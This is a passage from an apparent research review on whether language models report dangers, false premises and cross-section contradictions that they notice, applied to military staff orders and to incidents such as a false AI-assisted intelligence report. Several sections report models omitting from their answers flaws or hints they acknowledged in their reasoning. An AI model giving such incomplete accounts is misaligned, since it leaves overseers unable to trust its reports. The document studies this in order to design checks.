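
Shin concludes that the developer matters more than model size, but the comparison mixes older and newer models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and Opus 4.8 from 2026. Being recent does not ensure that a model reports the findings, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from 2026, omitted about half of them.

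Another experiment varied the number of questions about the nodule. With no question, the models analysed the whole text and always reported the danger. One narrow question cut the reporting rate almost to zero. With three questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate recovered to 88%, but the OpenAI models' rates stayed at zero.

Shin attributes this pattern to output scope, or how much the answer is meant to cover. Answers to one question averaged 189 characters and answers to three averaged 1,046, compared with 1,770 for the open analysis. The extra length evidently let Claude Haiku mention the danger. But the OpenAI models omitted it at every length when they were asked about the nodule, so an officer cannot rely on asking for more detail.

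The scoring probably overstated some of the omission rates. Two small language models judged the answers, and in most of these experiments they read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When judges read the full answers in the later run, the reporting rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini under the focused instruction were 20% and 19%, about twice the original figures. Updates to the models may explain some of the increase, but the first count could easily have missed a warning near the end of a long work-up. Shin checked samples of the judgments but did not use independent medical experts.

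### Did the models simply obey?

Shin argues that obedience makes the danger worse, because a model that follows a badly chosen task more faithfully will omit more. One could object that a model that leaves out a collapsed lung is only doing what the user asked. Shin replies that the instruction also causes the omission in the gorilla experiments, where people miss the gorilla while doing what the researchers told them to do.

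The reply works well for the focused instruction. A model asked for a detailed work-up of a nodule can still mention a collapsed lung, and most patients would expect a doctor to do so. The reply is less convincing for the exclusive instruction, where the user has told the model to say nothing else. An assistant should arguably break that instruction when a life is at stake, but if it complies, we can't tell what it noticed.

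The comparison with people is also imperfect. Many people in the gorilla experiments say afterwards that they did not see the gorilla. Shin compared separate runs with different instructions and did not follow up a model's narrow answer by asking whether the text had contained anything else. The results therefore show that the request changes what a model reports, but they do not show whether the model recognised the danger while writing about the nodule.

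*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put hints in problems and checked whether models mentioned them when explaining their reasoning. The models did so in only 20.7% of cases, but when asked afterwards they confirmed seeing the hint in 99.4%. The second figure may overstate how often they had noticed the hint while solving the problem, because a model can read the hint again when asked about it and may be inclined to answer yes. Telling the models beforehand that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference.

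### Errors in the request itself

To report a collapsed lung, a model only has to repeat a dangerous finding that the text states correctly. To flag a false premise, it has to work out that something is wrong. Other researchers have tested whether models do this without being asked to look for errors, mostly by putting the error in the user's own request.

Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mis-prompt*, wrote almost 15,000 flawed questions, averaging 27 tokens. One asked for the other two of the three municipalities in Ortegal, a district in Spain that has four. GPT-4o accepted the number and named two, one of which is not in Ortegal. Zeng and colleagues mixed the test questions with an equal number of sound ones and scored 13 models by F1, a measure that is high only when a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms:

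F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 for detecting an error was 47%. F1 combines precision and recall, which is another name for the detection rate. Claude 3.5 scored highest at 64%, and GPT-4o scored 44%.

These models are old, and the average includes spelling, grammar and punctuation errors, which an assistant should often ignore. GPT-4o scored only 6.5% on those errors but 73% on factual errors, the category most relevant to false premises. It scored only 41% on faulty logic.

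Showing Qwen-2.5-32B one example of a flawed question and a good response raised its detection score from 51% to 70%. Further training on such examples raised it to 98%. The example in the prompt also tells the model what the user wants, so part of the first gain comes from asking. The score after training may also be inflated, because the sound questions came from a different source and the model could have learned to tell the two sets apart by style. Still, a staff could easily add an example of a useful flag to its template and test whether it helps.

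Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, inserted an error into each of 1,200 mathematics problems and gave the flawed problems to 15 models, with and without an instruction to check the premises. The table shows how often eight of the models correctly reported the error.

| Model | Not told to check | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
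| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini could identify most of the errors but almost never reported them unless asked. A headquarters that tested it only by requesting a review would not have known that it was leaving out errors it could identify. Li and colleagues did not report how often the instruction to check for errors led to false alarms on the sound versions.

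Without the instruction to look for errors, models did best when a problem contained two directly contradictory statements. They did worse when an error in a worked solution came before a new question that did not depend on it, which is similar to asking for a task list from an order with an error elsewhere. They did worst when they had to continue a solution that already contained a mistake, which is similar to a battalion staff asking an assistant to turn a flawed brigade order into a battalion order.

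Newer models do better but still miss many errors. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, each with data about the user and the items on offer. In one case, the user wanted a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data did not include type sizes. The best models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 58% to 60% of the flawed requests.

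Overall, the 11 models objected to 77% of requests that relied on information missing from the data and 63% of those that contradicted the data or themselves. They objected to only 10% of requests that left out something the model needed to know. A reasonable guess is often a good response to a vague request, so this low rate is less of a concern. The models wrongly objected to only 0.55% of sound requests, or about 24 in 4,400 responses.

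In these three tests, as in VeyraBench, the error was in the user's request, not in an attached document. A model can complete a task list without dealing with an error elsewhere in the order, so the rates in staff work may be lower.

Chen, Wu and Chang also removed irrelevant data from 400 cases and kept the data that exposed the error. A combined score for detecting the error, explaining it and responding well rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1. But whoever trimmed the data already knew what the error was, as with SPOT's single pages.

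### Noticed in the reasoning, missing from the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can sometimes read it. In one problem from Li and colleagues, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but another statement gives the amount as 182 yards. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction and discarded the fraction. Its answer gave a total based on 182 yards and did not mention the conflict.

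A model that notices a flaw in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer is doing the same thing as one that chooses between two bridge ratings without telling the officer. In the responses where Chen, Wu and Chang could read the reasoning, the model identified the flaw there about 79% of the time. In 27% of those cases, its answer did not mention the flaw. This omission rate was 20% for GPT-5.5 and between 26% and 31% for the other six models. For requests that contradicted the data or themselves, the rate was 23%.

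*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a larger gap using a different kind of test. Researchers gave 12 open models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. A hint about a test answer differs from an error in an order, so that percentage probably does not apply to orders.

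If an assistant displays its reasoning, a planning staff could have a second model search that reasoning for conflicts that the answer omits. This would catch some of them with little effort, but not problems that the first model never wrote down. In 11.8% of the cases with misleading hints, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Some developers also do not show users the full reasoning.

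### A second reader with an open instruction

Shin tested a remedy that does not depend on the first model's reasoning. GPT-4o mini wrote a narrow report on each of 24 radiology texts and omitted the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with its original text and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It identified all 24 omitted findings.

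To count false alarms, Shin repeated the process with 24 texts that contained no danger apart from the nodule. The second model raised a false alert in three of them, or 12%. In one it disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and in the other two it flagged the report for leaving out reassuring or negative statements. It did not invent a dangerous finding in any of the three. With so few texts, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

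The perfect recovery is less surprising because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already reported nearly all the dangers when Shin gave it the open instruction, and the second reading was much the same task. GPT-4o mini had done equally well under that instruction, so running the same model again with a broader request might also work, though Shin did not test this.

A fresh session may help when a model reviews its own work. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models often work out the right answer without saying that an earlier claim was wrong. The models named and rejected the claim more often when researchers presented the same words as coming from someone else. Telling the models to distrust themselves did not have this effect. An officer checking an AI-written task list should probably submit it in a new session as a document to review, instead of asking the assistant that wrote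 it whether it made a mistake.

Evidence from human medicine gives some support for using a second reader. In a study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists on a routine reading missed brain lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different goals when experience or training cannot keep people from missing things.

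### Extracting tasks from an order

No experiment here asked a model to extract tasks from a long document, so applying the results to an operation order is inference. A request to list the tank battalion's tasks is similar to Shin's focused instruction, while a template that allows only the task, time and unit is closer to the exclusive instruction. Most models would probably omit the bridge conflict more often with the template, and the officer would see no sign in the clean layout that anything was missing.

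The conflict on Route Amber is harder to report than a collapsed lung because the model first has to connect a 60-tonne tank with a 40-tonne rating in another part of the order. But the rating also bears directly on a task the officer requested, whereas the collapsed lung had nothing to do with the nodule. This makes the conflict easier to report, since a model checking the crossing has a reason to look at the bridge table. Because these differences have opposite effects, we cannot use Shin's percentages to predict how often a model would flag the bridge.

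An open instruction also needs more careful wording for an order than for a radiology text. Orders describe minefields, enemy artillery and other dangers on almost every page, and the plan already accounts for most of them. A second reader told to report everything dangerous would produce a long and mostly useless list. It would be better to ask the reader to compare each task with the packet, report any statement that makes the task impossible or contradicts something it assumes, and quote both passages.

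A simpler option is to add a column for conflicts to the task list. Reporting the bridge conflict would then be part of the job, and the officer would not need a second session. But the model would still have to find the conflict while extracting the tasks, and an empty column might lead it to invent conflicts. The template should include a note that most entries will be blank.

Either method will take some staff time. If a second reader raised false alerts on 12% of tasks, it would raise about five on a list of 40. A staff could probably check five quoted passages in a few minutes, which seems worthwhile if the check also catches the error about the bridge. However, Shin's 12% comes from whole short texts, and the rate for tasks drawn from a long order could be much higher or lower.

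The second reader also needs the original packet. Shin's reviewer could recover the omitted findings because it had the text they came from. If a staff gives the reviewer only the task list and a summary of Annex G that omits the 40-tonne rating, the reviewer cannot discover that the tanks should not cross.

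## Contradictions between distant sections, read whole or in parts

When the main body of an order conflicts with an annex, reading either one alone will not reveal the conflict. Suppose one officer checks paragraph 3 of the brigade order, which sends the tanks across the bridge, and another checks Annex G, which gives the bridge's limit as 40 tonnes. Neither passage looks wrong by itself, so both officers can truthfully report no errors, and a chief of staff who combines their reports would conclude that the order is sound.

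Models that read a whole document have found most of the contradictions that researchers planted between its sections. When five copies of the same model split the document between them, they missed nearly all of the contradictions.

People find contradictions hard to spot too. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write legal-style documents and plant contradictions in them. Human reviewers rated the documents as coherent and detected the contradictions in only 43% of cases.

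For models, combining passages may now be a bigger obstacle than length. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.5 on the shortest documents and 71.8 on the longest. But models scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that needed evidence from across the document than on those that needed a single passage. They averaged below 49 out of 100 on two groups of tasks that included locating contradictions. Those groups also included finding spelling errors and following long dialogues, so the average is not a detection rate for contradictions.

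### ContraDoc

ContraDoc is a set of 891 documents, about half of which contain one sentence that contradicts the rest of the document. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) reports ContraDoc results for two models that were already old. Each model read the whole document, stated whether it contained a contradiction and quoted the sentences involved. In some runs, the researchers then asked the model to review its answer and change it unless it was very confident.

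| Model | Prompt | Detected | False alarms | Quoted the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One question | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | Question, then review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaMA3.2-90B | One question | 61.6% | 25.4% | 41.2% |
| LLaMA3.2-90B | Question, then review | 26.7% | 11.9% | 19.6% |

When asked one question, GPT-4o reported a contradiction in two-fifths of the clean documents, so its "yes" was weak evidence of one. In 23% of the contradictory documents, it correctly reported a contradiction but did not quote the planted sentence. An officer who received such an answer would look for the problem in the wrong place.

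Reviewing the answer raised GPT-4o's d′, which combines detections and false alarms, from about 1.0 to 1.5. It lowered LLaMA's d′ from about 1.0 to 0.6, because LLaMA dropped more than half of its correct detections.

Tan and colleagues also joined documents in pairs, giving each new document two contradictions. When asked several times, GPT-4o flagged 88% of these documents but quoted both planted sentences in fewer than 5%. A staff that has found one conflict in an order therefore has little reason to think it is the only one. To catch missed contradictions, the researchers delete the quoted sentences and ask again until the model finds nothing more. On the original documents, this raised the share in which GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence from 53.6% to 63.4%, but tripled the number of sentences a reader would have to check.

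ContraDoc's documents average only 37 sentences. No two sentences in them are far apart by the standards of an operation order.

### One reader or five

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) tested what happens when several agents (running copies of a model) divide a document among themselves. Fukui planted 16 contradictions in four long documents: a fund prospectus, a software licence agreement, a clinical platform specification and a cloud infrastructure specification. The licence agreement, for example, has two clauses that would each be fine without the other. One sends all disputes to arbitration, while the other sends disputes about termination to the Tokyo District Court.

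In one condition, a single agent reviewed the whole document. In the other, five agents each reviewed different sections, and the system combined their reviews into one report. A separate model compared each report with an answer key and counted a contradiction as detected only if the report showed that the two sections conflicted. Ten reviews of each document gave every model 160 chances to detect a contradiction.

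| Model | Detected, one agent | Detected, five agents | Share of detection lost | False alarms, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 92.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 96.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 91.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% | 82.3% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% | 65.9% | 9.4% |
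| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 98.3% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 97.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Every model that could find the contradictions alone lost about two-thirds or more of its detection rate when five agents shared the work. Llama rarely found them even when working alone, so its fall to zero means little.

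The group format alone probably does not explain the loss. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents reviewed a software specification. One paragraph required the software to process data instantly and also to save it in a batch once a day. The teams detected that contradiction in 99.2% of 125 runs, whereas the same model, again in groups of five, detected 5.6% of the contradictions between sections. The earlier experiment used keyword counts, a more lenient scoring method, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

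### What the agents could see

Fukui's explanation is that no agent saw both halves of a contradiction. The transcripts make this less certain, because in one run two Opus 4.7 agents wrote in private notes that clauses from at least four sections of the licence agreement all favoured the same party. These agents evidently knew about more than one share of the document, yet the final report flagged none of the four contradictions.

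Fukui concludes that the agents perceived the defects but gave them no weight in the report. The notes don't fully support this conclusion, because a reader can notice that a contract is one-sided without noticing that two of its clauses cannot both apply.

Some of the loss may have come from how the agents worked together and how their reports were scored. The agents in the earlier study were characters with names and personalities, and the later transcripts show a similar team discussion. One Grok-4 run ended with the agents wondering whether an absent colleague called Emma would speak, instead of discussing the contract. Fukui also scored only the first 8,000 characters of each report, or roughly 1,300 words, so any contradiction mentioned after that point counted as missed. A planning staff's software would not normally include invented colleagues, so its losses could be smaller.

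### The labelling fault and the re-run

The study also had a fault that could have invalidated its main result. Before submitting the paper, Fukui discovered that the labels telling each agent which sections to review came from an earlier project. They named the sections of a generic technical specification, which did not match those of the four documents. An agent told to review sections that its document did not contain might miss a contradiction for that reason alone.

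Fukui decided how to interpret a re-run before doing it, then corrected the labels for the prospectus and the clinical specification and gave the two halves of each contradiction to different agents. Using Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, one agent detected 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%) and five agents detected 12 of 80 (15.0%). This relative loss of 83% was almost the same as before, so the faulty labels were not its main cause for this model and these documents. Fukui did not repeat the corrected test with the other models.

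The five agents did better on the clinical specification (25%) than on the prospectus (5%). Fukui suggests that some of the contradictions in the specification may have fallen within one agent's share, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that all eight were split. If Fukui is right, the rate for contradictions that really were split is below 15%.

### Fewer misses and more false alarms

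Successive Claude models missed fewer contradictions in the five-agent condition but raised more false alarms on clean copies. The table's false-alarm percentages count four chances per review, one for each contradiction Fukui had removed. Per review, false alarms rose from 1 in 24 for Sonnet 4.5 to 6 in 24 for Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, an increase an officer would notice. Models from the other five developers raised 3 false alarms in 480 chances, compared with 21 for the Claude models, but they detected almost none of the contradictions.

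The later Claude models may have become better at telling contradictions from sound text, or they may just have objected more readily. Fukui favours the second explanation because d′, a measure of discrimination, was 0.59 for the first model in the series and 0.66 for the last, with lower values in between. The evidence is thin, since the figure for Sonnet 4.5 depends on a single false alarm and the last step in the series is a change of setting, not a newer model.

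Fukui links the trend to stronger alignment training (training a model to behave as its developer intends), but did not examine how Anthropic trained these models, which also differ in size and ability. The paper's results table gives no false-alarm rates for a single agent, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the much higher detection rates of the models that read everything.

### A search for real conflicts

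Fukui's results seem to favour giving the whole order to one model. But reading everything may not be enough when the conflicts are subtle, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They had Claude Opus 5 search for real conflicts in the OpenAI Model Spec, a long document on how OpenAI's models should behave, and two reviewers checked every conflict it reported.

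| What the model read at one time | Reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Whole document, as an agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| One section, original text | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| One section, extracted rules | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Related rules from any section | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Related rules from any section, with proof | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

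For the last method, the researchers first extracted 405 rules, each with the passages needed to interpret it. They sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups, which put rules from distant sections side by side. For each conflict it reported, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. Without these requirements, the model reported 221 conflicts from the same groups, of which only three were sound.

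Reading section by section, the model found only the conflict whose two rules were in the same section. When it read the whole document, it often found an apparent conflict between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. The same could happen with an order, for example if a note below the bridge table allows heavier vehicles to cross one at a time.

There was no answer key, so nobody knows how many conflicts all six methods missed. The conflicts were also subtler than Fukui's, since many arise only in unusual situations. The Route Amber conflict is obvious once a reader has both numbers, so a good model that reads the whole order has a better chance of finding it than you would expect from the two zeros.

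One of the five confirmed conflicts involves false premises. One rule requires the model to transform text without comment when a program will use the output, and another requires it to point out false premises. If a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", the model cannot follow both. A staff template that feeds task lists into planning software could put an OpenAI model in the same position. The August 2026 version of the rules did not settle what the model should do. OpenAI has begun discussing the conflicts internally.

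### Annexes in different hands

None of these experiments used an operation order, so applying them to staff work is inference. A headquarters already divides its orders among staff sections: engineers read Annex G and logisticians read Annex F. If each staff section gives an assistant only its own annex, no assistant has both the tanks' route and the bridge's rating. Combining their reports may not help, because each assistant reports only the faults it found, and neither fact looks like a fault on its own.

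*SPD-RAG* (2026) describes two known problems with splitting a long text. One part may depend on information in another, and two parts may contradict each other. The bridge problem involves both, because the route works only if the rating allows it. According to *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025), existing methods often lose such connections when they merge the results.

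Search software can split up an order even when no one has decided to divide it. A search for the tank battalion's tasks may miss the bridge table because the table never mentions the battalion. Summaries can have a similar effect. In Teo and colleagues' reviewing system, a smaller model summarises a paper's appendix, and the main reviewer never sees the appendix itself. They chose this design partly because they had noticed that models understood long inputs less well. The summary focuses on experimental details, which suits a scientific paper, but a similar summary of Annex G could easily omit one row of a table.

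Reading a document in parts can improve detection. Nguyen and colleagues tested a system that read passage by passage, and it did better than a single pass, presumably because its running summary carried forward facts from earlier passages.

A staff that has to divide an order among assistants could therefore ask each one to list the facts in its part, including every load limit, timing and location, with their sources, as well as any faults it finds. Another assistant could group these facts by bridge, route or unit, much as Xie and colleagues grouped rules by topic, and check each group for conflicts. This would work only if that assistant could match "the Route Amber bridge" to the engineers' grid reference for it. If the packet fits in a single input, one model could also read all of it as an easy additional check.

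### When the missing text is the problem

An omission can be harder to find than a contradiction because there may be no second passage to compare. If engineers rate a bridge for 70 tonnes only while the river is low, and a clerk drops that condition when copying the rating into Annex G, the remaining sentences all agree with each other.

AbsenceBench, the test of missing text mentioned earlier, measures an easier version of this task because the model receives both the original and the shortened copy. In *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) reported that the best of 14 models averaged 71.2 out of 100 on inputs of only about 5,000 tokens. When they inserted stray lines into poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single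 lost caveat would be hard to catch. The AbsenceBench leaderboard still covers 14 models, with the same top scores as the paper, and has no results for current models, which may do much better.

The researchers suspect that the attention mechanism is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A reviewer cannot add such markers to an order without already knowing what is missing, but the order's writers can. A template could require engineers to enter "none" or "not assessed" under the conditions for each bridge, so that a blank would stand out.

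The reader can also work from a list of what the plan should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined models that check AI-written clinical notes. Verification confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses the models reported, but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. An automated search for a better prompt produced one that made the model check each expected item in turn. For a bridge, those items could be the load rating, the date of the assessment and any conditions on its use. If the staff still has the engineers' original report, the assistant should receive that too, because it would contain the lost condition.

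## Reports from exercises and operations

The U.S. military has used AI tools in exercises and in war, and several accounts of what went wrong are public. These accounts involve conditions closer to real staff work than tests on papers or invented contracts do. They are good evidence that a false statement can pass from one document to the next and look more reliable along the way, and some identify who stopped it. They cannot provide detection rates, because nobody had a full list of the errors to compare against the ones that were caught.

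The errors that become public are also an unrepresentative sample, because either someone caught them in time and reported them, or people died. If a planning staff misses a wrong bridge rating and the tanks never take that route, the mistake leaves no record.

### The brigade's training rotation

The three officers of the 101st Airborne Division who wrote for the Modern War Institute served on a brigade staff at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the Army runs large training exercises. They gave the division's order and its supporting documents to an AI tool, which listed stated and implied tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. The brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. It then produced three full orders, each in about 23 hours.

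The tools got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement), and miscalculated movement times by 30 to 60 minutes. They also invented plausible names for control measures (the lines, points and areas marked on a plan) that were not in the original order. The staff section heads caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as already checked.

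The tools introduced all of these errors. A section chief can catch an invented control measure by looking for it in the original order, but that comparison won't reveal a false premise that was already there. If the division's order sends 60-tonne tanks over a 40-tonne bridge, a task list that repeats the crossing matches the order. The officers do not say whether the division's order contained any errors, or whether they or the tools missed some.

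They write that the tool extracted tasks faster and with fewer errors than people scanning the order by hand, but they give no figures for either. The claim is plausible because a tired captain can easily skip a page.

The tool that most impressed the officers turned speech into an order. Their lead planner stood at a map and described a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft in the correct format. The officers valued the tool because it kept their concept and changed only its form, but a tool that does this well would also keep a wrong assumption. If a planner says that the bridge should hold but the engineers are still checking, and the draft shortens this to "cross at Route Amber", the draft has removed the only sign of doubt.

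One use of AI during the rotation came closer to a search for false premises. The brigade's executive officer had a tool write difficult questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. The officers found that the questions made the meeting more rigorous, but they do not say whether any of them exposed an error. Such a list could easily include a question about what each river crossing assumes.

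They recommend that a brigade keep a single authoritative version of its information, control changes to it, and name a person to validate each type of product. The first two measures should reduce the number of outdated bridge ratings in circulation. The third could leave a gap, because the person who validates the engineer annex may never read the tank battalion's task. Someone also needs to be responsible for comparing the two.

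### The Nellis experiment

In September 2025, the U.S. Air Force compared AI tools with human planners in the third of a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It held the experiment at a Las Vegas site run by a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the tools. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem as the tools, such as moving aircraft to another base. The output was a set of alternative plans, called courses of action.

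Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one. Henley does not give the other tools' scores, so the comparison is between the best tool and the typical person.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, added large qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97% had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material before its tool used them. The human planners worked outside their normal training, under deliberate time pressure, with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. One of them had two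 years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, which was part of the scenario.

The cleaning can hide false premises. Anyone who makes a set of spreadsheets and written guidance consistent has to settle any conflicts between them. If they choose the wrong figure, the tool receives consistent data and cannot detect the mistake. Ohlund does not say whether the company found any conflicts. A brigade that has to issue a warning order within an hour of receiving the division's packet has little time to prepare data this way.

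The experiment suggests that software has an advantage in remembering details. People and tools both received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, roughly the length of the Clean Sweep order. People often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. A reader who has forgotten the 40-tonne rating cannot notice that it conflicts with the tanks' route.

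Still, the 97% measures how well a tool plans with the information it receives, not how well it checks that information. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes a viable plan as one that could work given constraints such as fuel and available forces. If a briefing spreadsheet had overstated a missile's range, a plan based on that range might well have passed. Ohlund's team also observed no hallucinations (false content that a model makes up), but using a wrong figure from a briefing would not count as a hallucination.

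The results of the previous experiment, DASH-2, were less favorable to the tools. They produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the machine plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes an Air Force general who described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War still rated the software as accurate as people, which could be consistent with the general's account if the people also made a fair number of mistakes.

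The Department of War reported that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One flaw evidently made many plans invalid. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If only 70% were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. No staff could check all 6,000, and comparing them with each other might not help, because plans that share a wrong assumption can all agree.

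According to the War on the Rocks commentary, experienced operators were still needed to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some plans unworkable. This is close to the skill the Route Amber problem requires. But the commentary doesn't report how many such assumptions the operators caught, and none of the accounts mentions errors that the organisers had planted.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

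In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the U.S. military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes its two stages.

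An analyst at Special Operations Command first entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an official intelligence report, and sent out the report.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found the chatbot's error and called off the operation, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also recounts.

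The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the claim look like a document that commanders are used to trusting. Models may also defer to an authoritative source, as *Pushback in a Haystack* found with textbooks. If a staff had then written a boarding order, the *Situation* paragraph would probably have stated the cargo as fact. An assistant asked to list the boarding team's tasks would then have had little reason to question it.

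The model may have formatted the report without objecting because, as Chen and colleagues found, models often accept false premises when a user wants finished text. But nobody has published the analyst's prompts, and CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If the second request contained only the finding and not the manifest, the model had nothing to check the finding against.

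An assistant reading the finished report would face the same problem. The officials found the error by investigating how the analyst produced the report, which the report itself may not describe. Analysts could make such a check easier by attaching the relevant lines of the manifest and marking which conclusions came from a chatbot. An assistant could then compare the claim with its source, or at least flag that the source is missing.

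CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't judge how easy the mistake would have been to spot. One source said this was not the only such error, but that doesn't show how common they are.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S. war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. U.S. intelligence still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. It had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

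The classification was a false premise, contradicted by newer information. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official targeting database and the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

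*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the military's targeting platform displayed general alerts about records that needed checking again. Senior commanders set the alerts aside. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

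The analyst's remark was about changes at one particular site, whereas the alert showed only that a record was old. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, so many records presumably carried the same alert. A commander could not tell from it which target was a school. That does not excuse ignoring the alert, but it suggests that an assistant that labels information as old should also point out which parts of the plan depend on it.

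#### The role of AI

None of these accounts reports that AI created the false classification, which was years old by the time of the strike. The military entered it, along with data on other potential targets, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. The site became a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes with Maven.

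Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some personnel at U.S. Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why they did. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

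If the officials are right, some of the staff assumed the data were sound because the software gave no warning, when it may never have checked them. An officer could make the same mistake with a task list that contains no flags. Each assistant's output should list the checks it ran and the documents it ran them on, so that no one mistakes an empty list of conflicts for a completed review.

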